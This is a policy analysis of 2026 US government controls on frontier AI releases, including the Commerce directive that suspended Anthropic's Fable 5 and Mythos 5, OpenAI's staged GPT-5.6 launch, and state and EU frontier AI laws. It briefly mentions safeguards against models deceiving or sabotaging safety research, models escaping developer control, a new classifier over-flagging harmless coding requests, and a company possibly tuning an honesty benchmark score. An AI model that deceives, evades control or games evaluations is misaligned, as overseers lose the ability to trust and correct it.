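On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

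A May draft would have given the government 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to drop that draft at the last minute.

A developer could not tell from the order whether it covered a particular model. The director of the National Security Agency would set the threshold, using classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, James Sanders points out that secrecy gives officials more leeway over which models to include. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri adds that the order has no procedure for settling disputes over whether a model is covered. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned that the tests might never become public. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*,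 a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most staff at the laboratories have no security clearance, so they might not be allowed to know how the system worked.

Specialists disagreed about how much the order would constrain developers. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as a sign that the administration had little interest in regulating AI. Lawyers writing on Mondaq thought taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused could attract national security scrutiny. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute, and that the order named no such basis. But the government already had statutory powers over exports, and it used them ten days later.

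### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) calls the directive the first export control to target specific AI models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

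After Amazon researchers reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards, officials feared that hostile users could get around them. Officials also said they had lost trust in Anthropic. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to these concerns. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

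Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It considered the weakness minor, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

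The government's worry was plausible, since Anthropic had warned that Fable could cause serious damage without its safeguards. However, dozens of security executives signed a letter disputing that the reported weakness was unusual. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said that removing the models also hurt people who use them for defence, and that the normal response to a flaw is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. He also objected that officials were making decisions in private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was right (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

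The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals of all countries.

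It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Giving a foreigner controlled technology can legally be an export even on American soil, but a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the answers.

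A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June. Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated. Its wealth was of little use because a lawsuit can take years, and a frontier model may keep its lead for only a few months.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

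Lutnick attached conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, so Anthropic could face restrictions again even if it did everything it promised.

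In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to assign technical staff to help test them. It would also set up teams to work on priorities shared with the government and supply a "significant" amount of computing power. Anthropic did not say how much any of this would cost. It had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years, so only part of the cost is new.

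### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request and had shared their names with officials. The company also wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

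The administration reportedly approved customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. In early July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

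A White House official denied to Axios that there had been any approval, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI also described its decision as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's case. But OpenAI had just seen officials shut down a rival's models. It called the limited preview the strongest path to wider availability within weeks, which suggests that it expected a longer delay if it refused.

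The two cases together left customers with the following access:

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Selected partners | Not released |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not released |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Over 100 US organisations | Approved partners |
| 1–8 July | Public | Selected partners | Approved partners |
| From 9 July | Public | Selected partners | Public |

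### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $47 billion a year at the time, close to the pace that its later accounts imply for the second quarter. At that rate, it could have lost at most $2.4 billion in sales during the nineteen-day suspension. The real loss was probably far lower, because customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, and the two it withdrew had been on sale for only three days and had added little to the $47 billion.

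A better estimate starts from the revenue the new models would have added. If they would have raised revenue by 10%, the suspension cost about $245 million in sales. At 30%, it cost about $735 million. Customers who left permanently would add to the loss after the 19 days ended.

A clear rule of the same strictness would also have caused some of this loss. Suppose a published regulation had barred foreign nationals from models like Fable. Anthropic would have lost its foreign sales, but it could have set up nationality checks before launch and kept serving Americans. If half of the $245 million would have come from Americans, about $122 million of the loss came from the lack of warning, minus the cost of the checks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises developers and their customers to consider such checks, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

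Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a figure for actual losses. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that freezing a flagship model sends paying customers elsewhere, but gives no numbers. The Defense Department said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The move resulted from a separate procurement dispute, in which the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute was about what one customer could do with a product, so it is poor evidence about the cost of safety rules.

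Anthropic's accounts show no sign that commercial customers left in large numbers. But a loss of $245 million would be 2% of revenue in the quarter that included most of the suspension, and would be easy to miss amid rapid growth.

Mowshowitz attributes slower growth in the third quarter partly to problems with data retention, which may be connected to safety. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and admitted in its June statement that this policy had "real costs" with customers. But it adopted the policy before the directive, so any sales lost because of it are not a cost of the suspension.

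The effect on funding is just as hard to see. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May funding round. In June, Roytburg warned that investors would have to consider whether its valuation allowed for a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. Investors still bought about $79 billion of new shares in November, but fear of another directive may have lowered the price. If it did so by 1%, Anthropic received about $800 million less than it would have, which is more than the suspension cost in sales under either estimate above.

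Anthropic passes the solvency test easily. Even the $2.4 billion ceiling is less than 2% of the cash, investments and credit it had at the end of September. A younger laboratory with one product and a few months of cash might not have survived 19 days without that product, especially if it was trying to raise money at the time.

### Effects on release plans and safety work

Anthropic withdrew two models it had already launched, and OpenAI replaced an open launch with a limited one. Anthropic also committed to earlier government testing of future models, so the directive may affect its release schedule for years.

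How much of this was due to uncertainty depends on which rules would have applied instead. A clear law that gave officials 30 days to test every frontier model could have held up GPT-5.6 for more than 13 days. But OpenAI could have planned for a fixed 30 days, for instance by running its own final tests and preparing its computing capacity in the meantime. Learning of a delay shortly before launch is more disruptive, even if the delay is shorter.

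Developers seem to have kept their investment plans, since Anthropic's computing commitments were still growing in the autumn. Developers also kept releasing models. OpenAI launched its next one two weeks after the directive, though on the government's terms.

The effect on safety work is the hardest to judge because it depends on how serious the reported weakness was. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to fix it. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. If officials were right about the danger, their intervention made a widely used product safer, but if the weakness was as minor as Anthropic believed, its engineers spent two weeks on a problem because officials had noticed it, and the fix inconvenienced honest users.

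Anthropic had already made safeguards a priority before the directive, moving staff from other teams and doubling the number of people working on them in the month before launch. Sharing new safeguards with government testers, as it has promised to do, could improve them. The company has not said whether the additional teams it promised the government came from other safety work, such as research on whether models follow their developers' intentions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directive distorted its priorities.

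The executive order could distort safety work in two ways. Its threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so developers have less reason to prepare evidence about other dangers, such as biological weapons. It also covers only models developers plan to release. Sanders suggests this could encourage them to use more of their models internally, where a dangerous model might do harm before any official has tested it.

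### Voluntary review and de facto licensing

Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this ad hoc control did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. Much of the industry had backed Trump in the hope of less regulation, so the complaint is more telling than the usual corporate objection to rules.

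Even if Biden's proposed reporting rule had cost each company the $815,500 a year that one critic suggested, a 19-day suspension of a flagship model would cost hundreds of times as much. However, the rule would only have required companies to report information, whereas Trump's officials took products off the market. A clear law that kept Fable off sale for 19 days would also have been far more expensive than a reporting duty. The new controls were both harsher and less predictable than the proposed rule, so the comparison cannot show how much of the damage came from each.

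Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes company by company without clear rules. Others describe it as licensing. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary order had become an involuntary preapproval system, as the piece's author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps amount to it in practice. Officials restricted one developer's models, limited who could use another developer's model, and apparently decided when the public could have that model. Developers could infer from Anthropic's treatment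 what might happen if they refused a request. Conner does not oppose all intervention, and thinks another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable, because approving customers one at a time is close to licensing, whatever officials call it. Government experts helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. Anthropic then released it without any order to wait, and officials stopped it three days later. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and acted after the fact.

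An ordinary licence would have given Anthropic some protection, because officials who revoke one usually have to give reasons and hear an appeal. A developer that passes a known test can also expect a similar model to pass next time. In June, however, Anthropic learned only that a weakness it thought minor could be enough to stop a release.

The Pentagon dispute made the government's motives harder to read. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that officials were more annoyed with the company than frightened by the model. That is speculation, and the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later suggest that security concerns were not confined to Anthropic. But to predict the next intervention, developers need to know whether officials care more about a model's safety or a company's loyalty. If they can't tell, they may shift effort from safeguards to political relations.

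### Who gained

During the 19 days Fable was off the market, rivals such as OpenAI could sell their existing models against Anthropic's older ones. Fable then returned eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6, which briefly gave Anthropic the advantage. No published figures show that either company gained customers from the other's restrictions.

Amazon sells models that compete with Anthropic's, but it is also an investor in the company. Its researchers found the weakness that led to the directive, and some analysts told Roytburg that Amazon might benefit if the leading laboratory suffered a setback. But Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter came from Anthropic. Losses on that investment would have offset at least some of what Amazon gained as a competitor.

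Firms with early access benefited more clearly. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems while others waited, and OpenAI's approved partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. If a developer made four such launches a year, its approved customers would have a better model than their competitors for 52 days, or one day in seven.

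Without published criteria, a start-up had no obvious way to get onto the list. One founder at the New York roundtable in early June had worried about this. Thirteen days is unlikely to ruin many start-ups, though it could matter to one competing with an approved partner for the same contract. The practice could serve a legitimate purpose, since organisations that run power grids or banks need time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. Start-ups would have less to complain about if officials chose partners for that reason and published the criteria.

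Foreign customers lost the most access and had the least influence over the decision. Some European lawmakers said Washington had shown that it held a "kill switch", which strengthened their case for European AI. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that such restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. Moonshot and Alibaba launched strong open-weight models in July, but by then Anthropic's models were available again. Any benefit to Chinese companies would more likely come from foreign customers who no longer trust American supply than from sales during the 19 days.

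The largest companies may gain most from writing the rules. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for weaknesses in safeguards. A weakness would score higher if it gave an attacker more new capability, worked for more kinds of attack, took less effort to use, or was easier to obtain. Officials and developers struggled in June because they had no agreed standard for deciding when a weakness was serious enough to justify action. A common scale would reduce that ambiguity, but it would also let a few established companies define a standard that smaller developers may have to meet later. Anthropic invited other developers to join, but a small laboratory may not have staff to spare.

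### The undisclosed framework

The administration says it completed the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it has not published it. On 1 September, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued several agencies to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials were still withholding the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

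Secrecy probably helps established developers relative to new ones. Companies that take part presumably know at least some of the terms, and learn more each time officials test one of their models. A laboratory about to build its first frontier model lacks that experience, and may not know that its model will be classed as frontier until officials tell it.

The government could solve part of this problem without revealing its tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing a simple screen based on computing power or capability, as the government already does for exports of computer hardware, and keeping the detailed cyber tests classified. A developer could then find out early whether to expect a review, but still wouldn't know what result would satisfy officials.

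### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

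The deadlines make the timing more predictable, but the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may need to renegotiate what the auditors check. The expense is trivial for companies this large. The bigger uncertainty is what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The accord is voluntary, but so was the framework that Trump ordered in June.

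Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would replace some of this discretion with law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None had become law by 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Developers would know which agency could block a model but might have to learn from its decisions what it considered dangerous. They would be in much the same position as under the principles Schuett and colleagues recommend, with a regulator whose authority came from Congress.

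Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. That would settle whether developers need permission, so they would no longer have to guess whether a request was really an order. But it could also bring delays like the seven extra months that Stern found for the first medical device in a category, which is much longer than GPT-5.6's 13-day delay.

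The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about four months, so developers could release several generations of models before the new rules applied. Until then, Commerce could use export controls as it did in June, unless the final law prevented it.

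## Case report: safety laws whose meaning or timing was unsettled

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026 without an AI statute to guide it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do have statutes on frontier AI, but all four leave important terms unsettled, and legislators rewrote or postponed parts of two of them while companies were preparing to comply.

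### Three state laws with one design

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study. Companies choose and publish their own safety practices, and officials check whether the companies follow them.

California's law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, for instance through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer must also publish a report with each new model,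 tell the state every three months about risks from its internal use of AI, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Each violation can cost it up to $1 million. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared these duties with those in other frontier laws.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Schuett and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring principles, but SB 53 does not set even a broad goal, such as an acceptable level of risk. Each company decides what to promise, and its promises then bind it much as detailed rules would.

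New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same design. The table lists them alongside the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, as METR describes them.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Training threshold (operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, with exceptions |
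| Revenue above which most duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | Similar | Similar | 3% of worldwide revenue |

State AI laws place fairly similar requirements on frontier developers, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm Skadden, describes an emerging "patchwork". A company that writes a framework for California has done most of the work for the other two states. Reporting every incident within 72 hours would usually satisfy all three, which also share a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The differences between the laws add a little to compliance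 costs, but developers can read them in the statutes.

New York's law did change a good deal. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2025) described a bill that would bar the release of models posing certain risks. NYU Stern's business and human rights centre reports in *Show Your Work* (2026) that New York also initially passed a requirement for independent audits, then dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. The governor signed the law in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's.

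A developer that had started preparing for audits in New York would soon have had a use for that work, because Illinois enacted its own audit requirement in July 2026. Technology companies lobbied strongly against it, though Anthropic did not. The auditor checks whether a developer followed the required procedures and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

Some questions about California's law are still open. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), advises the state on which companies such policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report came out in November, ten months after the deadline for large developers to have their frameworks ready. One of its authors now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, so the state may well use the advice.

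### When a company's own wording becomes law

SB 53 doesn't say which safeguards are adequate, so much of its ambiguity is in documents the companies wrote themselves. A public dispute about one of these documents began within six weeks of the law taking effect.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. In the model's safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated it as the company's first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by launching the model without those safeguards.

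OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but called its own wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

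OpenAI could have settled what its framework required by adding a sentence to it before the launch. Determining whether the model met the condition would have been harder, because OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. Clearer wording in a framework or a statute cannot remove that kind of doubt.

OpenAI adopted the reading that let it release the model and explained that reading in the safety report. The uncertainty did not delay the release or threaten the company's finances. If the Midas Project is right, users got a model without safeguards that OpenAI had promised, so the ambiguity left the public less protected. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, which left other developers without an official answer about how to read such promises.

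The fine gave OpenAI little reason to be cautious. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, about every eight minutes, and the one-month delay in the earlier example would cost it $565 million in sales. A company of that size would lose less money by paying hundreds of maximum fines than by waiting a month. If developers obey SB 53, they probably do so to protect their reputations or to avoid trouble with officials.

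In July, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) they thought a model OpenAI was using internally had met the company's definition of "critical" cyber capability, a level that requires certain safeguards before development can continue.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year. By then OpenAI had a separate document for legal purposes, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

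SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the risk assessments it makes under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, the dispute is about whether that summary can leave them out. If it never assigned them, it broke its own framework. An outsider can't tell which happened, but an auditor like the one Illinois will require could.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The state had opened a formal investigation in August into an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September it sent OpenAI a subpoena and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the lawsuit, the attorney general accuses the company of misleading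 and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, which is a much vaguer standard than anything in SB 53. A developer that fully follows its framework could still face such a claim, and it might not learn what "unreasonable" means for AI testing until a court rules.

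### Whether the laws reward vaguer promises

A company that must keep its promises but can choose what to promise has a reason to promise less. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer could announce that it did "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks and still comply. A developer could also drop a promise by publishing a new policy.

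Anthropic and OpenAI have since put their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company will handle legal requirements beyond that policy in separate documents. OpenAI followed in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it meets "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further, a distinction OpenAI (2026) made when it announced the new document.

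Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that these changes weaken safety. She calls Anthropic's legal document significantly thinner than its scaling policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If she is right, Anthropic is legally bound only to vague promises, while its detailed ones remain voluntary. Her article draws on the Midas Project's own tracking of company policies, so it gives an accuser's side, but anyone can compare the published documents.

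Anthropic writes that its legal document sets out how it assesses and mitigates cyber, weapons, sabotage and loss-of-control risks, and that much of it reflects practices it has followed for years. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control, which its voluntary Preparedness Framework does not assess.

Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, dropping a commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The change was probably not a response to SB 53, because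 Anthropic had already put its legal promises in another document and gained little legal protection by weakening this one.

Precise promises can fail too. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a programming model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to such models. It later released another model that scored 49%. That model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have worked on the score until it was just below the limit.

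Google had made a vaguer promise, to evaluate any update that brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. "Material" is open to interpretation, but it is hard to see how nearly tripling the score would not count. Google told Gallagher that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further tests before the launch. A week later it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety report.

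These cases are good evidence that the laws led companies to write separate and more cautious legal promises. They don't show that the laws made anyone's safety work worse, because companies also bent or abandoned promises that no law enforced. Developers, and not just governments, can create ambiguity too. Under SB 53, a developer can lower its own legal risk by writing vague promises, which tell the public less about what it will do.

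Audits will help only partly. As Gallagher points out, a developer audited against an undemanding framework will probably pass. She would prefer a system like American accounting, in which an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. She also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, who considers the law's lack of prescription a strength because nobody can yet say which technical standards are best. They may both be right, since a legislature could require a framework to cover certain subjects and attach a safeguard to each level of risk, without choosing the safeguard.

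### Developers near the line and companies that build on their models

The two-part threshold in the state laws is easier to apply than it may look, because a developer knows its revenue for the previous calendar year. Illinois also gives a company that newly qualifies as large at least 90 days before its audit duty begins. A smaller developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has to report critical incidents, but is exempt from most other duties. The revenue test also partly addresses Sacks's fear that a fixed computing threshold will eventually cover ordinary technology companies.

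The computing threshold will cover more models over time. xAI's Grok 3 became the first notable model above 10²⁶ operations in February 2025. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The threshold can also miss capable models. A developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, to get much of the large model's ability with far less computing power. New York's law originally covered distilled models and added a second test based on the cost of training, but the March 2026 amendments removed both. A developer that had prepared a distilled model for New York's rules may therefore have found the model exempt. Few companies publish how much computing power they use,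 so outsiders would struggle to notice a developer that stopped just short of the threshold to avoid the law.

The EU handles the same problem with more discretion. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can also designate a model below the threshold. This discretion allows the EU to correct cases that a fixed threshold would misclassify, but it leaves developers near the threshold less certain how their models will be treated. California's test might cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, but a company can usually work out for itself whether its model is covered.

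Companies that build products on another firm's model have few direct duties under the state laws, but the laws will affect them through their contracts with developers. In *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law firm Thompson Coburn tells clients that frontier developers may require these companies to use a model only for purposes they have disclosed, report misuse and incidents, and cooperate with audits. A ten-person start-up would then take on some obligations from a law that exempts it. The contract would state those obligations, but the developer could change the terms whenever it reinterpreted its own duties.

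### The threat to displace state law

On 11 December 2025, after Congress had failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage states from regulating AI. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force that would sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened some states with the loss of federal funds. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. Developers therefore still had to obey SB 53 when it took effect three weeks later, while the federal government looked for ways to stop laws like it.

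According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Colorado, Utah and Texas were among the states that withdrew or trimmed AI legislation under pressure from the order, while California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. Colorado's law covered automated decisions about people in areas such as hiring, so the companies whose early preparation was wasted there were mostly users of AI rather than frontier developers.

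In August 2026, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still warned that the federal government might challenge some state laws. By then Congress was the bigger source of uncertainty, because its proposals changed every few weeks. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would make much of the three states' approach federal law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced all three state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, pointed out that if a court struck down the bill's federal duties, its ban on state rules could survive, leaving developers with neither federal nor state rules in these areas. By December, none of the three leading bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

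A developer could have ignored most of this uncertainty without much harm. Nearly every version of the rules kept the same core requirements, published frameworks and incident reports, so work done for California would remain useful. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI asked Congress to adopt that core, under the name "reverse federalism". The uncertainty mattered more for duties that only one state imposes.

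Illinois's audits are the obvious example. Suppose a developer can prepare for them now for $4 million, or in a hurry next year for $5 million, and thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress will override the requirement before then. Waiting costs $3 million on average, so the developer waits. The sum is trivial for a company of this size. But if every large developer waits, auditors will have few customers to learn from before 2028, so the first audits are likely to be worse.

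### Two European calendars

News reports often confuse two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could begin enforcing them a year later. Separate rules for high-risk systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or medical care, were due to apply from August 2026 for some products and August 2027 for others.

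In 2026 the EU postponed the second set through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. It did not change the dates for frontier models. METR's summary, updated the next day, still gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

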